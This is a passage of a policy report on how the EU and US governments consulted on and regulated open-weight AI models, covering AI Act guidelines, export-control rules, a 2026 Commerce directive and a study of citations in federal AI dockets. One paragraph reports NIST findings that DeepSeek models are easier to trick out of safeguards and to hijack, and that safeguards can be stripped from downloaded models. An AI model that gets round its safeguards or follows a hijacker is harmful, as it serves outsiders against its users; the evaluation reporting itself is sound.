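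| Point | April 2025 proposal | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions a licence may contain | Credit to the developer and the same or similar terms for copies | The same, plus proportionate safety restrictions |
| Checks on who downloads the model | No restrictions on access | Allowed for safety, if they do not discriminate unfairly |
| Paid technical support | Counts as earning money from the model | Counts only if users need it or have to buy it |
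| Collecting users' personal data | Allowed for security, compatibility or interoperability | Allowed for security only |
| Training that makes a model general-purpose | More than 10²² FLOP | More than 10²³ FLOP |
| Further training that makes a modifier a provider | More than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | More than a third of the original model's training |

The dispute over licences centred on Meta's Llama models. On 10 April, 31 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to rule that they were not open source. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), objected that Meta barred people from using Llama to train other AI systems and required developers of very successful products to negotiate a special licence. The AI Office's April proposal would already have excluded such terms. In July the Commission made this explicit by listing examples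 of terms that disqualify a licence, including a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of users. The list does not name Llama, but it covers the licence the members described.

The members had less success with their complaint that companies were hiding information about training data. The Act's conditions for the exemption cover weights, architecture and instructions for use, but not training data, and guidelines cannot add to them.

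One company's response to the consultation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is public because it is in the German parliament's lobbying register. The document does not name its author, but the register's timestamps suggest it was Microsoft. The company asked the Commission to confirm that licences approved by the Open Source Initiative qualify as open source, and that Llama 4's licence and RAIL licences, which ban certain harmful uses, do not. The Commission did not adopt the initiative's list. It accepted proportionate safety restrictions, which may allow some RAIL licences to qualify, although the members of the European Parliament had understood open source to mean no restrictions on use.

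The rules on earning money moved further towards what the company wanted. A small firm that gives away a model and sells optional help with installing it would probably have lost the exemption under the April proposal, which closely followed the Act's recital on the subject. Under the July guidelines, the firm keeps the exemption as long as the free model works without the paid help. Firms may also sell premium versions with extra features. They lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, or if people can reach the model only on the firm's own website and have to pay or see paid advertisements there. The company had asked for a still narrower definition of earning money from a model, which would count only income from uses outside the open licence.

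The Commission changed the threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with duties of their own, from a fixed amount of computation to a share of the computation used to train the original model. Under the April proposal, a hospital group that used 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to retrain an open model would have become a provider, even if the original had taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the July guidelines, the group would have to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the original amount. If it cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead.

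The AI Office had also proposed that a modifier should take on the systemic-risk duties if its own training pushed the model's total training compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. The company objected that a small firm could cross this threshold with a trivial change to a model just below it, which might discourage firms from making safety improvements. The rule does not appear in the July section on modifiers. Hundreds of others also responded, so it is impossible to say whose argument persuaded the Commission.

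The Commission explained at least one change in a footnote to the guidelines. It raised the threshold for general-purpose models because some of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover. The footnote does not mention whether a commenter pointed this out. BSA (2025), a software trade association, warned that a rigid computation threshold would create legal uncertainty, but the Commission kept the method while admitting that it was imperfect. The company's request to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP was outside the scope of the guidelines, because the figure is in the Act.

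### Software for reading the responses

Officials can read hundreds of responses, but some EU consultations draw thousands. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues built software to analyse such responses (*Traceable by Design*, 2026) and tested it on the consultation for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law unrelated to open models. The Commission received 4,325 responses between July and October 2025, most of them short messages typed into a web form.

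The software converts attached documents into text, splits them into paragraphs, and discards those that look like fragments or stray characters, judging by their length and their mix of letters and digits. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, then lists the topics in each remaining passage and must quote the passage to support each one. The researchers gave the model seven topics from the planned law and let it add others. The model assigned 15,368 topics, supported by 20,951 quotations, and 99.1 percent of the quotations matched the original text. About one in nine of the assigned topics fell outside the original seven. These included age verification, censorship by payment companies and ownership of digital goods.

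Officials can use the quotations to check each claim against its source, which nobody could do with the single percentage that Ball obtained by giving the whole NTIA docket to a chatbot. But a quotation can be accurate and still illustrate the wrong topic, and Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet systematically tested how good the topics are. Like topic modelling, the software does not record which side people took. It works worst on tables and itemised recommendations, so it is likely to miss more in detailed submissions from organisations than in short messages from individuals.

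Bertaglia and colleagues say that the software can be reused for another consultation with only new instructions and data. An earlier study by Di Porto and colleagues used simpler methods to group 830 responses on the AI Act and two other digital laws by subject. Neither study tracks whether comments made it into the final text.

### The European design and the American docket

Anyone can comment on an American docket. The Commission also accepted responses from anyone with relevant expertise, but it named the groups it most wanted to hear from, and a standing body of participants responded to several drafts of the code. The repeated rounds gave the Open Source Initiative a second chance after its first objection failed, while NTIA's commenters had only one chance. But a long process favours organisations with staff in Brussels, and outsiders find meetings between drafts harder to follow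 than written comments.

NTIA published the comments on its open-weights report but no draft. The Commission published a draft of its guidelines, but readers can see few of the responses beyond those that respondents or a lobbying register have made public. The AI Office said in its 2024 questionnaire on the code that it might publish contributions and would publish a summary of the results. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, published the questionnaire with its own answers.

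For two other consultations, on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited uses, the Commission had the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, analyse the answers to all 88 questions (IDPC, 2025). A similar analysis of the guidelines consultation could show how many respondents wanted looser rules on paid support, and whether they were mostly businesses.

### The position in 2026

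The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer that wrongly believes its licence qualifies as open source therefore risks a fine for missing documentation.

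Open-source groups prepared a joint response to draft guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, which were open for comment until 3 June 2026. In *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, Maris (2026) raised only one concern, whether open-source models could feasibly be required to mark their output, and thought the existing position probably dealt with it. The Commission has also proposed amending the Act through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the package largely results from lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

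The definition of open-source AI is also still disputed outside the exemption. *Europe and Open Source AI* (August 2026) calls it unsettled and recommends that the EU use the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum standard for public funding. That definition requires detailed information about training data, which the exemption does not. If the EU followed this advice, a model could be exempt from the documentation duties and still be ineligible for public funding.

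## Decisions on open weights taken without prior comment

NTIA took comments on a report, NIST on voluntary guidelines and the White House on a plan, none of which was binding. When the Commerce Department imposed a binding control on model weights in January 2025, it published no proposal beforehand and took comments only afterwards. In 2026 the government made or considered several more decisions that affect open-weight models, and companies tried to influence them through open letters and private meetings.

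### Why export controls are exempt

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, usually by requiring a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses, under a 2018 statute. One section of that statute, titled *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code, exempts the bureau's work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the bureau does not have to propose a rule, take comments or respond to them. The exemption also covers the part of the Act that lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. An exporter whose objection the bureau ignored therefore has no ordinary way to sue over it, though a constitutional challenge may still be possible.

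The Administrative Procedure Act has an exception for military and foreign affairs, but an agency may have to defend its claim that a particular rule qualifies. The bureau does not have to make that argument for most of its work, because the export statute exempts nearly everything it does. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with the reasons for them, but the public has no such right.

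The exemption dates from 1949. According to ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), Congress gave two reasons for it, that the controls were a temporary extension of wartime measures and that they were closely tied to foreign policy and national security. ACUS, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, thought the first reason plainly no longer applied after more than 40 years. It thought the second didn't justify exempting everything, because much of the work resembled other agencies' licensing and the narrower exception would still cover sensitive rules. It asked Congress to repeal the exemption.

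Congress kept the exemption in 2018, but the corresponding section of the new law omits a passage that had encouraged public comment. The 1979 version, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, said that Congress wanted export rules issued as proposals "to the extent practicable", with a meaningful chance to comment. If the department had to act at once, Congress wanted it to take comments afterwards and reissue the rule once it had considered them. Nobody could enforce this in court, but it gave officials a reason to consult.

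### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. Most of it limited exports of the advanced chips needed to train large models. A smaller part required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models.

The bureau treated weights as harder to protect than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It therefore planned to refuse most licence applications. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner countries, such as Germany and Japan, could hold the weights in most places without a licence if they met security conditions. The table shows which models and uses the new control covered.

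| Model or use | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Closed weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Licence required, with exceptions for partner countries |
| Closed weights less capable than the best published model | No licence |
| Published weights | No licence |
| Published weights with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training | No licence |
| Use of a closed model through its developer's online service | No new restriction |

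The bureau gave three reasons for not controlling published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a control at that level would have covered nothing. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. And it found that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It cited benefits to small research groups working on safety and cyber defence, companies that had built translation software on open models, and governments and independent researchers who wanted to assess the models' dangers.

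These reasons are consistent only for a limited time. The bureau thought that closed models above the threshold would make dangerous activities significantly easier, and that the theft of even one set of weights could be disastrous. Publishing an equally capable model's weights would give everyone what the bureau feared a thief might get. Raschka and AISI later measured that open models match closed ones within months, so the bureau could expect to face that problem soon after closed models crossed the threshold.

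The exemption for weaker closed models depended on how capable open models were. If a company published a model as capable as a typical one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer need a licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download for free. The text did not limit the comparison to American releases, so a Chinese developer could apparently have loosened the American control on closed models by publishing a strong model of its own.

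### Whether the rule drew on NTIA's docket

The bureau cited NTIA's report twice, once beside its statement that published weights would need no licence and again when it promised to monitor the risks of open models, as NTIA had recommended. It cited none of the 332 comments that NTIA said it had relied on.

The comments to NTIA may still have influenced the rule indirectly, since both agencies belong to the Commerce Department and the bureau weighed benefits against risks much as NTIA had. But the bureau described the exemption as consistent with its "general practice". Export regulations have long left published technology largely uncontrolled, so the bureau would probably have exempted published weights even if NTIA had never asked for comments. The bureau also gave no source for its example of the translation companies, so readers cannot tell whether it came from a commenter.

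The preamble describes a year of discussion with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, but mentions no consultation with companies or the public. Technical experts in government advised on using training computation to decide which models to control. The bureau admitted that better measures might emerge. Outside comment might have helped with the choice of measure, as it may have helped in Europe, where the Commission raised a similar threshold after its consultation.

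### Comments after the fact

In a separate notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) invited the public to an online briefing on 15 January, two days after the rule took effect. It gave people until 15 May to comment and let them file confidential business information alongside a public version. NTIA had told commenters to leave such information out of their comments, so the bureau's procedure was better suited to collecting what laboratories know about unreleased models.

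The bureau also postponed most of the compliance requirements until 15 May, explaining that this would give people time to study the rule and comment before they had to obey it. But comments were due the same day, which left the bureau no time after the deadline to correct any serious fault they exposed.

The docket held 67 comments by 17 May, according to the rule's Federal Register record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). NTIA had received about five times as many, though this decision had far greater legal force. Few individuals may have felt able to comment on 41 dense pages about chip quotas. The rule also left open models unrestricted, which removed the subject individuals had written to NTIA about.

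Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Its evidence was mostly about chips. Anthropic reported that Huawei's newest AI chip did half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese laboratories had increased their training computation about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American ones. It took the slowdown as a sign that export controls were working. But the bureau dates its first controls on advanced AI chips to October 2022, most of a year after the slowdown began, which weakens that argument. Anthropic disclosed that Epoch AI considered some of the underlying estimates speculative. The company sells closed models that compete with Chinese ones, so it stood to benefit from the policy it recommended.

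The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the opposite view, arguing that American developers need their models to be used around the world because that use gives them data for research. This is a better argument for online services than for downloadable weights, since developers do not see how people use copies on their own computers. The rule put no new restrictions on online services, so developers would still have been able to collect much of that data.

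Among the safety groups' comments, IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) stressed the strategic advantage that countries with the best models might gain. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covered export controls in general, including how officials should update them as developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. This matters for any fixed threshold, because if better methods halve the computation a model needs, a developer can use half as many operations to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ and stay outside the control.

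MIRI's comment is dated 14 May. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the bureau had begun to withdraw the rule on 13 May. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and said that it would publish a formal notice of withdrawal and later issue a replacement. The government's regulatory agenda then listed the rule under the title "Rescinding".

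Officials gave up the rule two days before comments on it were due. They may have read the comments that had already arrived, some of which had asked for changes in the direction the administration took. But an agency waiting for evidence would have had no reason to announce its decision before the deadline. The new administration disliked its predecessor's rule and the compliance date was about to arrive, which is enough to explain the timing.

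### The reporting rule of September 2024

Four months before the diffusion rule, the same bureau had proposed another rule and taken comments on it. The proposal would have required companies to report every three months if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or if they owned a very large computing cluster. Their reports would have covered how they protected the model's weights and what they had found when testing it for dangerous abilities. The requirement would have applied whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights.

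The bureau opened this proposal to comment from 11 September to 11 October 2024 because it relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act. That Act also exempts its regulations from the usual procedure, but it separately requires at least 30 days for comment and written responses in the final rule. Congress can therefore protect consultation in a national security statute.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule, even though the bureau had sought comment on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order had told the department to collect these reports, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The bureau could still have finished the rule under the Defense Production Act, which remained in force. Commenters who had answered its questions about how often to report and where to set the threshold never received the responses that the law would have required with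 a final rule. Within eight months, the change of president had ended both this proposal and a rule issued without prior comment.

### The June directive and the threats to Chinese models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an even quicker method than an interim final rule. It sent Anthropic a directive requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers, including Americans.

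The directive did not cover open weights, but it shows how much the department can do without public comment. In the diffusion rule, the bureau left people free to use closed models through online services and presented this as a benefit. Seventeen months later, the department treated such use as an export that needed a licence, and it announced the change in a letter to one company. The public could read the text because Bloomberg published it four days later. Foreign customers who lost access to the two models could still download any open-weight model.

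Commenters are good at pointing out practical problems like Anthropic's difficulty in checking nationality, as they had done with NIST and the drafters of the European code. The department might also have learned of the problem in a day's private conversation with Anthropic, if it had asked and been willing to listen. Or officials may have known about the problem and accepted it.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. The list normally restricts what Americans may supply to a foreign company, so it is less clear how it would stop Americans from running weights that anyone can already download. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary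 Scott Bessent said that the White House could impose sanctions on the laboratories.

The main public complaint against them concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) describes a White House memorandum of 23 April that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI of using distillation to build Kimi K3. These accusations concern how a developer made its model and do not show that the model is more dangerous to the people who download it, which is the usual question in arguments over marginal risk.

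Evidence on the second point came from NIST's tests of DeepSeek's models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the tests found the models much easier than American ones to trick out of their safeguards and to hijack. Hijacking means that an outsider gets the model to follow the wrong person's instructions, which should worry a company that builds a product on it. The weaker safeguards matter less for the argument about misuse, since users can often strip the safeguards out of any downloaded model.

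Several leading American laboratories had asked Congress for antitrust protection so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested granting this only to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. It argued that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. The institute did not propose a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a general ban. He wanted controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

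### The letters and the closed framework

On 24 July, three days after reports of Bessent's threat, 32 companies and industry bodies published a joint statement called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They asked policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They also asked the government for targeted measures against unlawful distillation that would not restrict ordinary use of the technique.

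Most of the signatories' points, on cost, competition and control of data, had appeared in comments to NTIA two years earlier, some with better support. They also said that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They conceded that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace. EconoTimes observes that the statement gave arguments but reported no actual savings.

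By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google. Like the size of a template campaign, the number reflects the organisers' reach and adds no evidence about risk. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines people use to run downloaded models, so they gain from open releases even when they do not publish the models.

Google signed the joint statement, although in 2024 it had urged a strong presumption against publishing the weights of a class of future models. The two positions are compatible, since a company may oppose early legal restrictions and still think that developers should hold back their most advanced models. OpenAI, which had asked for risk assessments before the release of the most expensive models, also signed. Because the statement was joint, neither company had to say whether it still held its earlier view or what had changed its mind.

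While the signatures accumulated, officials were finishing a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. An executive order from early June had asked for a framework under which developers would volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. EconoTimes notes that the relevant section did not authorise compulsory licences. In early August, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework was final and that the White House did not plan to publish it. One leaked detail was that it did not cover open-weight models.

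*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 4 August officials described the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and said they were considering whether to extend it to open-weight models. The July statement may have helped to win the exemption, or officials may have decided on it in June. Tech Brew suspected that the administration just wanted more American open models. No draft, final text or list of submissions has been published, so outsiders can tell even less about the statement's influence than about that of a comment to NTIA.

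*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the industry took its case to Congress in December. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that had also commented on the European guidelines, told lawmakers that open-weight models benefit companies in many industries, partly by lowering costs. Independent evidence supports the claim about cost in at least one field, since AISI found a large difference in price between an open and a closed model on the same hacking exercises. To judge whether the savings are worth the risk, lawmakers would need evidence from people other than software companies.

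### Speed and secrecy against a public record

Speed matters because open models can catch up with closed ones in less than the nine months NTIA took to get from the executive order to its report. Advance notice could also defeat a restriction on publishing weights. If the government announced in March that it might ban the release of a certain class of model in June, a developer could publish in April, and no later rule would recover the copies. That is a good reason to issue such a ban first and take comments afterwards, as the law already allows.

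The same reason hardly applies to a hosted service. Anthropic could turn off its models on any day, so a week's notice would have allowed at most one more week of foreign use. Even a week might have been too long if officials feared a particular misuse, but the public could not tell from the directive whether such a threat existed.

Secrecy also lets officials use intelligence and lets companies speak frankly about weaknesses in their models, but not all of this requires closed meetings. The diffusion rule's docket accepted confidential filings with public summaries, and an agency can describe in general terms the conclusions it drew from classified evidence. In a closed meeting, however, nobody has to disclose who attended, what they asked for and whether they got it. Firms with staff in Washington benefit most from this, much as industry benefited from regular contact with EPA's staff before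 the air pollution rules.

An open letter is better than a closed meeting because anyone can see who signed it and what they want. It is also quicker than a docket because companies don't have to wait for an agency to ask for comment. However, the signatories choose which questions to address. In answering NTIA's questions, Meta had made an admission about regaining control of released weights that counted against its own case. In July 2026 nobody asked the signatories how much money open models had saved them, or which capabilities they would not want published.

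Of these decisions, the framework for reviewing models would have been the easiest to open to public comment. It was voluntary, officials spent about two months writing it, and they briefed the leading companies on its contents. They could have asked the public what kind of testing suits a model that cannot be recalled after release, without revealing their planned tests. Universities and small developers that publish weights, and hospitals that depend on them, could then have responded before officials decided whether to include open models.

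## Evidence cited across forty federal AI dockets

Outsiders cannot check what evidence officials heard in the private meetings of 2026, but a docket preserves what commenters put in writing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran and colleagues, November 2026) examines comments on federal AI proposals to find which kinds of commenter support their claims with sources. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators with technical material, but much weaker evidence about who tells officials things they did not already know.

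### How 13,698 comments became 2,664

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of notices and rules, for eight terms, including "Artificial Intelligence", "Frontier Model" and "Open Model Weights". From the 208 results, they assembled 40 dockets with 13,698 comments. The dockets include requests for information and proposed rules.

The largest cut removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of them, and nearly all the others were form letters, half of them no longer than 113 words. The researchers also removed duplicates, including pairs of letters whose text was more than 90 percent the same. They kept only the first file in each submission because they found that later files were mostly copies or supporting material such as research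 papers. They therefore did not count a study that a commenter attached but did not cite in the letter.

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude look up what each organisation did and assign it a federal industry code. Claude chose the right code for 84 of 100 test cases. The researchers kept the 953 organisations, out of 1,582, for which Claude rated its confidence above 0.9, and classed another 54 by hand. They then grouped the codes into businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society, universities, and government bodies, with individuals as a sixth group. More than 500 organisations seem to have dropped out at this stage, perhaps because they were obscure or hard to place. Some wrong codes will not have affected the results, since a software company coded as a data processor still counts as a business. Random errors would also tend to make the groups look more alike, so they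 are unlikely to have produced the large gaps the researchers found.

The appendix gives the search terms but does not list the 40 dockets. NTIA's 2024 docket on open weights is probably among them, since the title of NTIA's notice contains "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's 2025 docket almost certainly is, because the near-duplicate letters that Tran and colleagues print come from the artists' copyright campaign. If they collected all 10,068 of its comments, that docket supplied nearly three-quarters of the original total. According to the paper's model of evidence types, the 2,664 comments left after filtering came from only 26 dockets, so the filters may have removed every comment from the other 14. The results pool all the dockets, so they cannot show whether commenters on open weights behaved like the rest.

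### How they found the citations

A language model extracted every citation from each comment, pairing the sentence containing the claim with the link, footnote or reference attached to it. The model's instructions varied with how a comment presented its sources. It was told to count a source only if the sentence carried an explicit marker, so a passing mention of a law did not qualify.

The researchers compared the model's output with citations people had marked by hand, and accepted near matches as well as exact ones. Even the worst match was usable, because the model had only copied a heading along with the sentence.

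The paper sorts the resulting 26,540 citations into four types, mostly by web address: websites (54 percent), research articles (20 percent), government resources (19 percent) and legal citations (6 percent). Websites include news stories and blog posts, but also technical reports that companies publish on their own sites. A laboratory that cites its own safety evaluation may therefore add to the count of websites rather than research. This could explain part of the low research figure for businesses, though the paper does not show how much.

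### Who cited the most

The main results are rate ratios, which compare the number of citations a statistical model predicts for two kinds of commenter. The model predicts that a business comment of typical length will cite about 4.0 sources. The rate ratio for civil society is 2.32, so the prediction for a civil society comment of the same length is 4.0 × 2.32, or about 9.3. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean fewer sources than a business comment.

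| Commenter | Sources, relative to business | Expected sources at typical length | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 | 8.16 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 | 3.39 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 | 5.57 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 | 1.13 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

The differences among the first four groups in the table are small enough to be due to chance, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. (The paper gives 7.84 in one place and 8.16 in another, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.6 and 14.6.)

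Compared with businesses, trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate, government sources at more than twice the rate, and research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms arguing informally and associations arguing in the legal terms that agencies use. That would suit companies that comment both in their own names and through an association, as several did to NTIA.

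These comparisons hold comment length constant. By the model's estimate, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company could match a university of the same standing by writing twice as much. Information capture depends on the total volume of material sent to officials, which a study of citations at equal length does not measure. However, the raw totals for research show the same pattern. Businesses sent the most comments, 709, but cited 748 research works, compared with 1,146 for universities and 1,302 for civil society.

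### Preprints and self-citation

Tran and colleagues checked each paper's status on the day the commenter cited it and found that 41.9 percent of research citations were to preprints, which researchers post before formal peer review. No type of commenter cited preprints at a reliably higher rate than another. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow, since some were recent.

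Preprints are hard to avoid in a field that moves this quickly. The paper behind the marginal-risk method was still a preprint when commenters cited it to NTIA in March 2024, a month after its release, and a peer-reviewed conference later accepted it. Officials use preprints too. According to a study cited by Tran and colleagues, preprints rose from 5 percent of citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024.

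They also counted self-citations, meaning citations to work by the commenter's own organisation. Research on the food industry had led them to expect that companies would do this most, but they found no reliable difference between kinds of commenter. Instead, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 54.8 percent of all self-citations, an average of 55 each. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Some concentration is expected because organisations that write long comments to many agencies have more chances to cite themselves, but organisations of the same type still differed widely after the researchers allowed for comment length and total citations.

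In Tran and colleagues' data, universities' own research made up 40.3 percent of the research works they cited, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. The researchers nonetheless write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Preprints made up 64.1 percent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present the difference as a subject for further study.

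The definition also inflates the self-citation rate of universities. A professor who cites a stranger in another department of the same university counts as self-citing. If a comment has several signatories, work from any of their institutions counts, so a letter like the one 21 academics sent to NTIA would almost automatically contain self-citations. A trade association that cites a study by one of its member companies does not count as self-citing, although the company has a direct interest in the argument. The trade associations' rate of 1.6 percent is therefore probably too low.

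### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The paper's title comes from a distinction political scientist Roger Pielke drew in 2007. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow officials' options towards a favoured one, while an honest broker widens or clarifies the options and leaves the choice to officials. If an agency asked what to do about a powerful new model, an issue advocate might send only evidence for keeping its weights private. An honest broker would set out the likely effects of withholding the weights, releasing them in stages and publishing them at once. Pielke also described a science arbiter, who answers officials' factual questions.

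Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because they cited every type of source at two to three times the rate that businesses did and favoured none of them. They place universities and government bodies closer to the science arbiter because each concentrated on the kind of source it produces. They call businesses issue advocates because they cited less and relied mostly on websites.

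The data do not support these labels. A comment can cite many types of source without presenting many options, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed. The Open Technology Institute and MIRI, both non-profits, wrote to NTIA as advocates on opposite sides, and citing more references would not have changed that. Tran and colleagues are closer to the truth when they suggest that the roles may belong more to particular organisations than to whole sectors.

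Coders could test the idea directly by reading a sample of comments and recording how many options each commenter seriously considers and whether they cite evidence against their own position. The academics' comments to NTIA about marginal risk would probably score well on the second measure.

### What a count of citations leaves out

A citation shows only that a commenter pointed to a source, which may be poor or may not support the claim. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. Health officials use a formal system called GRADE to rate how far to trust a body of evidence, and Bommasani argues that AI policy lacks mature procedures of this kind. Without them, a trade association's report on its own members counts for as much as a careful experiment, and the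 Open Technology Institute's mistaken table on openness does not lower its score.

Some of the most useful evidence needs no citation. OpenAI's account of disrupting state-backed hackers came from its own records, and Meta's concession about released weights came from its engineers' experience. Counting footnotes would miss this kind of evidence, which affects businesses most because a company can describe its own operations, while a civil society group usually has to cite someone.

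Reasoning can also be evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state, counts historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm. It gives the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. By that standard, MIRI's argument that a developer cannot undo a dangerous release is evidence that officials should consider, although how much weight it deserves depends on whether its premises are true. The experts also took feedback on a draft and discussed in the final version what they had changed, which NTIA never did.

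The researchers left out comments under two pages, almost all of which were form letters or came from individuals. This makes little difference to the comparison between organisations, but it makes the study a poor guide to what the public contributed. The AI company Imbue read more than 1,200 comments from individuals in an earlier NTIA docket, on AI accountability, and reported that most expressed genuine and often specific worries about their own lives. A short letter about a lost job or a fraudulent phone call may tell officials about a harm they had not considered, even if it has no footnotes.

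Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether any of this evidence influenced regulators. They studied the evidence commenters supplied but not the purpose of each citation, so a source that a commenter attacks counts the same as one the commenter relies on. How agencies use the evidence needs separate study, and Love's work on agency citations is a reason not to treat attention as influence.

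### What companies keep to themselves

Companies that cite little evidence could still have an information advantage if they choose which facts officials see. Interviews suggest that many policy experts worry about this. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in American AI policy.

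Agenda-setting, or shaping what officials regard as the problem, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as private meetings and dinners came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and "information management" (withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones) in 9. Interviewees pointed out, for example, that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only one interviewee raised the danger of companies overloading officials with information, citing the many industry comments on a NIST framework for managing AI risk as a possible case.

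Wei and colleagues and Tran and colleagues agree that flooding dockets is probably not the main way companies influence AI policy. But counting citations would not detect a company that withholds its test results and sends a short comment with four links. If withholding is the main problem, it might explain the low business figures. They might equally mean that most of the businesses had no relevant data, since the group covers every kind of firm and few firms train advanced models. Tran and colleagues do not separate developers from other businesses.

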